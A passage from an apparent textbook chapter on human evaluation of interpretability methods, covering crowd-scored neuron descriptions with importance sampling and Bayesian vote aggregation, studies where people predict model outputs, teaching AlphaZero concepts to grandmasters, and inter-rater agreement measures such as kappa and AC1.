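Existing image labels rarely match what a unit responds to, which limits their use as a substitute for asking people. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that a dataset with outlines of object parts had no labels for some of the things their latents detected, such as ship masts. Other labels were too coarse, and did not separate a minivan's windows from the rest of it. Existing labels would also be a poor substitute for asking people about a concept such as "funny", as the tags in MovieLens showed.

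### Scoring a description on the whole dataset

*Beyond Top Activations*, whose final version appeared in 2026, replaces the rating with a correlation over all the images in a dataset. For each image i, let aᵢ be the unit's activation and cᵢ be 1 if the described concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The researchers standardise both, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and write the results as āᵢ and c̄ᵢ. The score for N images is

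ρ = (1/N) Σ āᵢ c̄ᵢ

The correlation is high when the images that fit the description are the ones that activate the unit strongly. Images that fit the description but don't activate the unit lower the correlation, as do images that activate the unit but don't fit. The correlations in the dog example come from this formula.

The raters' task also changes. A worker on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk sees a description and 15 images, and selects the images that contain the concept. The worker doesn't know that a neural network is involved or which images activated the unit. A program uses the selections as labels and calculates how well they match the activations. This removes the temptation to see a pattern in ten photos that someone has grouped together, but the score now depends on the labels being right.

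The first obstacle is the cost of human labels. A batch of 15 images costs six cents, five for the worker and one in fees, so each label costs $0.004. The dataset, ImageNet's validation set, has 50,000 photos, so having three people label every photo for one description would cost $600. Evaluating a few thousand neurons this way could cost about a million dollars.

Labelling a small random sample doesn't work, because most concepts are rare. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos for each of its 1,000 classes, such as "ground beetle". A random sample of 180 photos would contain no photo from a given class about 84% of the time, and the correlation with a concept that never occurs in the sample is undefined.

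### Choosing informative images

The solution in *Beyond Top Activations* is importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. An image is informative if it contributes a lot to the sum above, in either direction. If the researchers already knew all the labels, the best choice would be to draw each image with a probability proportional to |āᵢ c̄ᵢ|. They know the activations but not the labels, so they let another model guess the labels. The model is SigLIP, which, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches a text. The chance of drawing image x is

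q(x) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 p(x)

where q_SigLIP is the probability based on SigLIP's guesses and p is the same for every image. Each label then gets the weight p(x)/q(x), so that images drawn too often count for less.

In the dataset of 1,000 photos, p is 0.001. If SigLIP gives one photo a probability of 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.0402. The photo is then about 40 times as likely to appear as in a random sample, and its label counts about a fortieth as much. If SigLIP gives another photo a probability of zero, the mixture still gives it 0.0002, and its label gets a weight of 5. The second term therefore lets raters correct SigLIP when it misses a relevant photo, and it caps each label's weight at 5. Bad probabilities from SigLIP make the result noisier but don't bias it.

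Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The next table, based on data from the paper's appendix, shows the average error as a share of the true correlation after labelling 180 images without mistakes. It groups 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's accuracy on their concepts, measured as the chance that SigLIP scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

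| SigLIP's accuracy on the concept | Neurons | Error, random sample | Error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

For about half the neurons, SigLIP recognises the concept almost perfectly, and the method works extremely well. When SigLIP is barely better than chance, the method saves almost nothing. SigLIP is likely to do this poorly more often on subjective concepts. CLIP, for example, had trouble recognising "healthy dish".

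A fallback for such concepts is to ignore SigLIP and draw images according to how far their activations are from the average. The researchers tested several versions, and drawing in proportion to the square of that distance worked best. It was much better than a random sample, though not as good as using SigLIP. The choice of model for the guesses made little difference. Replacing SigLIP with the original CLIP raised the error by about 5%, and replacing it with SigLIP 2, a newer and larger model, lowered the error by about 2%.

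### Correcting for raters' mistakes

The second obstacle is that crowd workers often get labels wrong, about 23% of the time in a trial with known answers. Suppose a concept is present in ten of 1,000 images and a single rater labels them all with this error rate. The rater will select about eight of the ten images with the concept and about 228 of the 990 without it, so only about 3% of the selected images will show the concept.

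Even a perfect unit, active on exactly the ten right images, would have a correlation of only 0.13 with the rater's labels.

The usual remedy is to ask three people and go with the majority. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule instead, which combines the votes with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has voted. Let β be the prior and η the error rate, and assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Then the odds that the concept is present are

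odds = β/(1 − β) × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes)

and the probability is odds/(1 + odds). With η = 0.23, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number. The researchers call the method Bayesian Rating Aggregation and use the resulting probability as the label. In its simplest form, the prior is 5% for every image.

The table shows what happens when three raters label the 1,000 images. The second and third columns give the expected numbers of images.

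| Yes votes out of three | Images with the concept | Images without it | Majority label | Probability, prior 1% | Probability, prior 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 12 | present | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 121 | present | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 405 | absent | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 452 | absent | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The majority label treats two "yes" votes the same as three, although an image with three is about eight times as likely to show the concept. As a result, it labels 133 images without the concept as having it, along with about nine that do. The perfect unit's correlation rises only to 0.21 with the majority label, compared with 0.35 with the Bayesian probabilities and the 5% prior.

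The true share in this example is 1%, so the prior of 5% makes the probabilities too high. This hardly matters, because the overall scale of the labels doesn't affect a correlation, and a prior of 1% would give a correlation of 0.36. The researchers found that priors between 2% and 20% worked well in their own data.

A more ambitious version uses SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior, so the estimate counts alongside the raters' judgements and can outweigh them. If SigLIP puts the probability that a concept is present at 0.9 and two of three raters say it is absent, the resulting probability is still 0.73.

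The error model is crude, because it gives a blurry photo of a beetle the same error rate as a clear photo of a dog. The researchers also tried a model in which the rate varied with the image and the concept, which did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine ratings of an image are too few to estimate how difficult it is. Raters' mistakes may also not be independent. If most people mistake a husky in a picture for a wolf, three "yes" votes for "wolf" are hardly stronger evidence than one.

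A deeper problem for subjective concepts is that the formula assumes each image has a true label and that anyone who disagrees with it has made a mistake. Suppose two out of three raters find a picture funny. With a 5% prior, the formula gives a 0.15 probability that it is funny. If 20 out of 30 raters find it funny, the probability is almost exactly 1. A third of the raters disagree in both cases, perhaps because they mean something else by the word, but the formula cannot represent a lasting division of opinion. It suits descriptions such as "ground beetle", which raters can be instructed to check with an image search. For "funny", the share of people who say yes would be a more accurate label.

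### How much the two corrections save

The researchers tested both techniques together on ten ResNet-50 neurons. For each neuron, nine workers labelled 600 images for a concept that ImageNet's labels also covered, which gave the researchers a correlation for comparison. They chose classes that seemed fairly unambiguous, so the error rate for vaguer descriptions may be higher than 23%.

In a simulation with the same error rate, random sampling with majority votes needed about 40 times as many labels as importance sampling with the Bayesian method to reach the same accuracy. The Bayesian method without importance sampling needed 25 times as many. The researchers estimate that using both techniques reduces the cost of a large study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

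With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between more images and more raters per image. About $2.20 per description buys 540 labels, enough for 540 images with one rater each or 60 images with nine. Using three raters on each of 180 images was among the best combinations. With the 5% prior, its expected error was about 25% of the correlation, and with the SigLIP prior it was about 20%. A single neuron's score is therefore only a rough estimate, but much of the error cancels out in an average over 100 neurons.

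The appendix to *Beyond Top Activations* also compares the human studies with SigLIP alone. SigLIP was about as accurate as 800 human labels per description combined with the 5% prior, or 100 human labels combined with the SigLIP prior. At 540 labels per description, a study using only human judgements would therefore have been slightly less accurate than SigLIP alone. Human judgements without SigLIP gave the best results only above about 1,000 labels.

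But this comparison treated ImageNet's labels as the truth and used clear concepts, which should suit SigLIP. With concepts that SigLIP recognises badly, people would probably outperform it much sooner. Better raters would also help, since crowd workers agreed with one another only modestly, while three of the researchers who labelled images for the same ten neurons agreed closely.

### Comparing five ways of writing descriptions

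The main study covered 100 neurons near the end of ResNet-50 and 100 near the end of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. Five methods each gave every neuron a description. Three raters labeled each of the 180 images per description, for a total of 540,000 labels.

CLIP-Dissect searches a list of words for the one whose CLIP scores across many images are most similar to the neuron's activations. INVERT can join several labels with "and" or "or", but here it was limited to one. Two newer methods use language models. DnD has one write a description from images that highly activate the neuron, and MAIA is an agent that runs its own experiments on the neuron. The fifth method, Linear Explanations, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. Here it was also limited to one concept, chosen to fit the whole range of activations.

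The next table gives the average correlation for each method. The standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02.

| Model and way of combining votes | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, majority | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-50, 5% prior | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
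| ViT-B-16, majority | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| ViT-B-16, 5% prior | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every row, and the methods based on language models did no better overall than the older ones. The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to explain all of a neuron's activations. DnD and MAIA focus on the highest activations, so their descriptions can be too specific, as "poodle" was in the dog example. Their descriptions also varied more in quality. MAIA produced some of the best, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but for some neurons it produced only "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't check against a photo.

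The result may not apply to language models in general. DnD used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and MAIA used GPT-4o from August 2024, both much less capable than the models of late 2026. The researchers also expect such methods to do better on SAE latents, whose highest activations should be more representative of their other activations.

All the scores are low, partly because the raters made mistakes. In the example with ten images out of 1,000, even a perfect description reached only 0.35. Some neurons are also hard to describe in a few words. The transformer had several neurons with scores above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, while no ResNet-50 neuron came close to a high score.

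### SigLIP's part in the result

The researchers used SigLIP at nearly every stage of this comparison. They used it to choose the five methods from a longer list, select the images for raters and supply one of the priors. Linear Explanations also worked out its descriptions from SigLIP's labels. The winning method may therefore have had an advantage unrelated to how well its descriptions fit.

The image selection is the least worrying of these, because the weights correct for it. The prior is more serious. Suppose SigLIP wrongly detects "rust" in many photos of autumn leaves, and a neuron responds to autumn leaves. Linear Explanations might then describe the neuron as "rust". When raters say the leaves aren't rusty, the SigLIP prior partly offsets their answers, and the wrong description scores too high.

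The 5% prior avoids this problem, and the two methods score much closer together with it. On the vision transformer, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with the SigLIP prior but by only 0.008 with the 5% prior. On ResNet-50, the lead shrank from 0.045 to 0.024. The paper's significance tests found no reliable difference between the two methods on either model with the 5% prior.

They did find significant leads over INVERT, DnD and MAIA, but the published p-values look too low. On ResNet-50, the reported p-value for the lead over INVERT is 0.008, but the published averages and standard errors imply a t-statistic of about 1.9, or a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.06. By the same rough calculation, only the lead over MAIA is clearly significant on both models. All five methods described the same kinds of neurons. If they all described the same 100, comparing their scores neuron by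 neuron might give a clearer answer.

The drop in the lead does not prove that SigLIP favoured the winner. A good prior removes noise, which should raise every method's score, with larger gains for good descriptions. If noise had reduced all the scores by the same proportion, though, removing it would raise them by the same proportion. On the transformer, switching to the SigLIP prior multiplied the score of Linear Explanations by 2.4, MAIA's by 2.3 and CLIP-Dissect's by only 1.7. The gap between Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect looks like favouritism, but MAIA gained almost as much as Linear Explanations without using SigLIP to write its descriptions. On ResNet-50, INVERT gained proportionally more than Linear Explanations did.

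The researchers repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior, and Linear Explanations ranked first again, scoring 0.179 on ResNet-50 and 0.259 on the transformer. They conclude that the choice of model doesn't affect the ranking. But SigLIP 2 is a successor to SigLIP and may make many of the same mistakes, so this is weak evidence against bias. A prior from an unrelated model would be a better test, though CLIP might introduce a similar bias towards CLIP-Dissect.

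A version of Linear Explanations that learns from dataset labels instead of SigLIP would also have helped to settle the matter, but it was not among the five methods in the crowd study. When scored with SigLIP, this version beat CLIP-Dissect on the transformer (0.270 to 0.185) and came slightly behind it on ResNet-50 (0.179 to 0.190). The method may therefore have a real advantage on the transformer, although these scores still depend on SigLIP.

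*Beyond Top Activations* also reports a check in its appendix that uses neither raters nor a SigLIP prior. For each class in a dataset that ResNet-50 had not been trained on, the researchers chose the neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well its activations picked out images of that class. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used above for SigLIP's accuracy, Linear Explanations scored 0.787 on CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes such as ships and frogs, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.763 and DnD 0.697. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly tied at 0.727 and 0.726.

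Linear Explanations is therefore a sensible first choice for neurons of this kind, but the evidence that it beats CLIP-Dissect is weak. CLIP-Dissect is also much faster, taking about five minutes to describe every neuron in the ResNet-50 layer, compared with about an hour for Linear Explanations and an estimated 255 hours for MAIA.

The single-concept limit probably lowered the score of Linear Explanations. With four or five concepts per neuron, its score on ResNet-50 rose from 0.241 to 0.377 when SigLIP was the judge. To check such a description with people, researchers need labels for every concept in it, so longer descriptions require more labelling. They are also harder to understand, which the correlation does not take into account. The correlation also does not show whether a non-expert rater knew the concept, so in a crowd study, simple descriptions may score higher than accurate ones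 that require specialist knowledge.

Like the forced-choice tasks, these scores measure only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output. When a model generates images or text, people can judge that effect directly, as they did with Peterson and colleagues' altered faces.

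## Tests of whether people can use the concepts

Tests of use measure how well people do a task that requires some knowledge of the model, such as predicting its output. A person can find a description clear and agree that it fits, yet still be unable to use it. For example, an editor might approve the label "slapstick comedy" for a latent but have no idea which films the recommender will suggest when that latent is active.

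### Predicting what the model will do

In forward prediction, a person sees explanations of a model and then predicts its output for a new input. For example, a participant might learn which concepts a classifier relies on and then predict whether it will label a new film review positive. Most people can guess how a good classifier will label a glowing review, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the explanations helped. Researchers therefore need a baseline, which can be the accuracy of a group that gets no explanations or of the same people before they see any. If people predict the classifier's label correctly for 70% of reviews without explanations and 76% with them, the explanations raised accuracy by six percentage points.

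Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn that people can do well on such tests without understanding the model. One reason is that an explanation can reveal the answer. In their study, LIME, a method that estimates how much each word or feature contributed to an output, also displayed the predicted output, so people could have copied it. The researchers therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. People can also score well by ignoring the model and giving the correct answer themselves, since the model is usually right. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the test between inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong.

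The study's 32 participants, all students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave more than 2,100 answers about film reviews and census records. They predicted either a model's output on a new input or how the output would change after an edit to the input. Without explanations, they were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. Of the five kinds of explanation, only LIME clearly helped with the census records, adding 11 points, and none clearly helped with the reviews. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case added about 10 points on the questions about edits. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

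Two other studies had similarly discouraging results. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during training and see the model's new outputs and explanations. They then predicted outputs for unseen texts only slightly better than chance, and the explanations made no difference. This held even for linear models, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) tested people on the same ten reviews before and after they saw explanations of other reviews, and found no general benefit.

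The results look much better for ECO-Concept, a text classifier that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They designed it to learn 20 concepts without human labels and to base every output on how strongly those concepts are present in a text. During training, a language model stands in for the user and checks whether each concept makes sense.

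The researchers compared ECO-Concept with three other methods that find concepts without labels. They used 20 beer reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, and 20 news articles, which the models sorted into four topics. The 24 online participants first classified the texts themselves. They then saw one method's explanations, predicted the model's outputs and rated their confidence. Three people answered each question.

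| Explanation | Beer, accuracy | Beer, confidence | News, accuracy | News, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Three people each answered 20 questions, so ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel amounts to only one answer out of 60 on the beer reviews and two on the news articles.

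The improvement over no explanation is larger, but Hase and Bansal would object to the design. Participants had to predict the model's output for a text using an explanation of that same text, which showed how much each concept contributed to each class. ECO-Concept picks the class with the largest total, so a participant could find the answer by comparing the contributions, without knowing what any concept meant. The question also changed between the two rounds, from classifying the text to predicting the model's output, which may explain some of the increase.

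An intruder task in the same study adds to the suspicion. With ProtoTEx's concepts for beer reviews, people found the intruder among four texts only 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet with ProtoTEx's explanations, they predicted 95% of the outputs. Since they recognised so few of the concepts, they probably based many of their predictions on the displayed contributions.

### How many concepts people can handle

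Some explanations use far more than 20 concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classified a photo as a bedroom. The explanation adds up scores for 37 concepts, including 4.2 for a bed, minus 1.5 for a coffee table, and 1.3 for sky. To use it, a person has to notice which of these things are in the photo.

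The researchers tested this on 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant looked at a photo and marked every concept on a list as present or absent. A program used the answers to score four possible scenes, such as "bedroom", and the participant then chose the scene that the model had supposedly predicted. Different groups got lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Another group saw ten example photos that the model had assigned to a scene, with no concepts.

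| Explanation | Concepts in the photo that people recognised | Median time per photo | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants with longer lists spent more time on each photo but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds per concept with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. Rushing may explain part of the drop in recognition. The researchers gave participants in the 32-concept group five photos each instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

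The number of concepts made almost no difference to the predictions. In the three concept groups, a prediction counted as correct if the participant's marks gave the highest score to the scene the model chose. The researchers used only photos for which perfect marks would lead to the right scene, so every error came from a mistake in recognising concepts. Because of this selection, the test also didn't capture the main weakness of short explanations, which is that they match the model's output less often.

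Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example photos, but their study was too small to rule out a useful advantage. If the published standard deviations describe differences between participants, the five-point gap between eight concepts and example photos has a margin of error of about 15 points. The study also had no group without explanations. All four groups did much better than the 25% expected from random guessing, but a participant might choose "bedroom" because the photo looks like one, without using the explanation.

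In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Bar charts showed how often each explanation's top scene matched the model's output. Of the participants, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Some participants cared most about correctness, while others stopped where extra concepts brought only a small improvement.

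The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts. This limit rests mainly on people's preferences, because the first part tested no longer lists and found that predictions got no worse up to 32. The measured results support an even lower limit, because people predicted as well with eight concepts as with 32, in less than 40% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations than these participants did.

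Existing methods use far more concepts than the limit. One concept bottleneck model, which first detects concepts and then uses them to choose a class, had 112. At 1.4 seconds per concept, a person would need more than two and a half minutes to check one photo. Two other methods use 660 and 1,197 concepts. The larger number is less of a problem because that method, NetDissect, uses the concepts to label single neurons, and someone who wants to know what one neuron responds to has to read only its label.

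The photo study used concepts like beds and sofas, which people can agree on when they see them. If a list included "cosy", two careful participants might mark the same photo differently and make different predictions. The explanation would then work only for people who used the word as the labellers did.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a more demanding test, because people can try to use a model's concepts to find better moves. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although the program never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts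 that people don't yet have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that explores possible sequences of moves. For a given position, the researchers took the sequence that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from the same search, and recorded the network's activations after each move. They then looked for a direction v that solves

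minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every move t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after move t in the preferred and the worse sequence. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most weights at zero, as the similar term does for an SAE's latents. (As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so the inequality needs a small margin.) Suppose the layer has two units, with activations of (1.0, 0.2) and (1.4, 0.6) after two moves of the preferred sequence and (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1) after two moves of the worse one. The first unit is higher in the preferred sequence both times and the second only once, so a direction with all its weight on the first unit works. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

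Most of the resulting directions were useless for teaching. To filter them, the researchers found other positions that satisfied a direction's constraints and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. They kept the direction only if this student then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in positions it had not trained on, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also checked whether each direction was easier to rebuild from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

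Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never received a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change in percentage points |
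|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which seems to overlook the missing puzzle in the last round.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated to the same square. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two afterwards. Schut and colleagues wrote their own description of the concept but warn that it may not capture it fully, so a survey about whether the description fits would have been hard to interpret. The puzzles could test the players without relying on the description.

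Together, the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance would produce a change this large about one time in 50. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error must be too low, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 with those counts. The gain is still significant, but by a much smaller margin than the published figures imply.

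Individual players' gains are less reliable. Only the first player's gain would be unlikely to occur by chance, and that player also started with the worst score. Someone who is unlucky in the first round will tend to improve in the second without learning anything. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to rounds, which prevents deliberate bias, but one set of four can easily be harder than another. Because each player studied different concepts, the results also cannot show whether some concepts are easier to learn than others.

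The most important missing control is a group of players who studied different positions. The researchers did run such a control on the AI student, which improved much more after training on examples of a concept than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This suggests that the examples share something a network can learn. But the grandmasters may have learned that these puzzles reward surprising moves, instead of learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that such experienced players already look for surprising moves, so they are less likely to be influenced. Testing players on concepts they had not studied would help settle the question. If they improved just as much on those, they would have learned a general habit rather than a concept.

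The experiment is still good evidence that studying a dozen or so examples can help people find a superhuman program's moves. The test needs a right answer for each puzzle, and AlphaZero is strong enough at chess that its moves can reasonably serve as those answers. A recommender's ranking of funny films can't be used in the same way, because an editor could learn to predict it perfectly and still have good reason to disagree with it.

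### Using response times to choose a model

Tests of whether people can use a model's concepts can also influence which model researchers choose. Many models may be about equally accurate on the same data, but some will be easier for people to follow. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used people's response times to guide the choice between such models in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*.

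They started with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions about the input. For one dataset, the trees predicted whether a mushroom was edible, and for another, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained 500 trees for each dataset and set an accuracy threshold of 95% for mushrooms and 80% for income. Participants saw a tree and the features of one example, and had to work out the tree's output. Anyone who follows the branches carefully will get the right answer, so the researchers measured speed:

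interpretability score = maximum time allowed − average response time

Testing hundreds of trees on people would take too long, so after each test a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimated the response times for the untested trees, on the assumption that similar trees take similar times. It gave every tree an expected time μ and an uncertainty σ, and the next tree to test was the one with the lowest μ − σ. For example, a tree with an expected time of 12 seconds and an uncertainty of 1 second has a value of 11, and a tree with an expected time of 14 seconds and an uncertainty of 5 seconds has a value of 9. People would test the second tree next because it might be much faster.

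The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the income data and nine for the mushroom data. They answered eight questions about each of ten trees. Average response times fell as the procedure went on. Practice could explain some of this, but when one person took the same quiz ten times, their time fell by only about two seconds, a small drop compared with the differences between trees. But with so few participants, none of the differences between trees were statistically significant.

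The procedure settled on trees with few branching points and short paths for the mushroom dataset, and trees that used few features for the income dataset. Lage and colleagues had not given it either of these measures. In simulations, they also found that optimising the wrong formal proxy could lead to a model that ranked badly on the right one, and that measuring the right proxy on a few examples often worked better. These results support asking people instead of assuming that the smallest model is the clearest, but the human evidence is only suggestive.

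Response times were noisy in an earlier pilot with crowd workers. After exclusions, 33 people tested one tree and 24 tested another. Their average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of two to three seconds. The first tree had the higher average but the lower median, at 26.9 seconds compared with 30.3. Running the whole procedure with samples of this size would have cost about $1,000 and might not have clearly identified the best tree. The later experiment had less noise because the same people tested every tree.

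Lage and colleagues also describe a version for neural networks, which fits a small decision tree to the network's behaviour around one input and times people as they use the tree. They tested this version only in simulations. Fast responses would show that the tree is easy to follow, but it might still be a poor match for the network's behaviour on less similar inputs.

### When ratings and performance disagree

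Ratings are much cheaper to collect than any of these measurements, and could replace them if people could tell which explanations helped them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped people foresee the effect of an edit. Participants gave some of the highest ratings to a composite of several kinds of explanation, but it raised their accuracy by only four points on film reviews and by almost nothing on census records. Neither change was statistically significant.

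This is weaker evidence against ratings than it first appears. Most of the explanations hardly helped, and the measured effects had margins of error of around ten points. Even perfect ratings would have correlated poorly with such small, noisy differences. The result for the composite is still a useful warning, because a study that collected only ratings would probably have recommended the composite.

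*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found the opposite mismatch. People scored significantly higher on a task when they got explanations they could act on, although at least one comparison with people who got no explanation was not significant. Ratings in the final survey did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one group got placebo explanations with no useful content, so a survey alone would not have shown the benefit. The researchers suggest that many participants did not consider the task important enough to need explanations.

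Confidence can also be misleading. With ECO-Concept's explanations, accuracy on beer reviews rose from 81% to 98%, but average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.45. With Cockatiel's, accuracy rose almost as much and confidence fell to 4.13. Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations increase people's trust in the model's predictions, but only the results on news articles support this, with a 0.11 increase in confidence. People may have found it easier to be sure of their own opinion of a review than of a model's.

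Ratings and performance do agree in some settings. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) used a computer model to sort navigation explanations into good, medium and bad. People rated the good ones as more helpful than the medium ones, and the medium ones as far more helpful than the bad ones. Better explanations also led to shorter paths. The differences in quality were large, and people can often tell whether directions would get them to their destination. It is harder to judge whether a list of concepts would help to predict a classifier's output, especially for people who have never tried it and seen how many of their predictions were wrong.

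## How far judges agree, and what disagreement means

Researchers usually combine several people's judgements into one label or score by averaging or majority vote. The result can look the same whether nearly everyone agreed or people split into two groups. A separate measure of agreement shows how much people differed, but finding out why takes more data.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is misleading for rare concepts, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will mostly agree whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the raw agreement Pₒ with Pₑ, the agreement expected if both raters kept their own rates of "yes" and "no" but gave the answers at random:

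κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Suppose two raters look for slapstick in 200 films.

| | Second rater: slapstick | Second rater: not slapstick |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: slapstick | 2 | 5 |
| First rater: not slapstick | 5 | 188 |

The two judges agree on 190 of the 200 films, or 95%. But each finds slapstick in only seven films (3.5%), so the agreement expected by chance is 0.035² + 0.965² = 0.9324, and kappa is 0.0176/0.0676 = 0.26. If they had each found slapstick in about half the films, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

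*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a more extreme case, in which two raters each say "yes" to 95 of 100 items and never agree on a "no". Their raw agreement is 90%, but their kappa is −0.05.

Critics consider such values unfair. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out, two raters may both say "no" to 188 films because they correctly recognise that these contain no slapstick, but kappa gives them no credit for this. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is much less sensitive to rare answers. It is 0.95 for the slapstick table. For one question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), only 11.8% of the answers were "yes", and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846.

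Reporting agreement separately for each answer is more informative, an older proposal that Shankar and Bangdiwala also describe. In the slapstick example, the raters applied the label 14 times, and four of those were on the two films they both called slapstick, so agreement on "slapstick" is 29%. Agreement on "not slapstick" is 97%. The lower figure is the one that matters to someone who needs examples of slapstick to fit a CAV.

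Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

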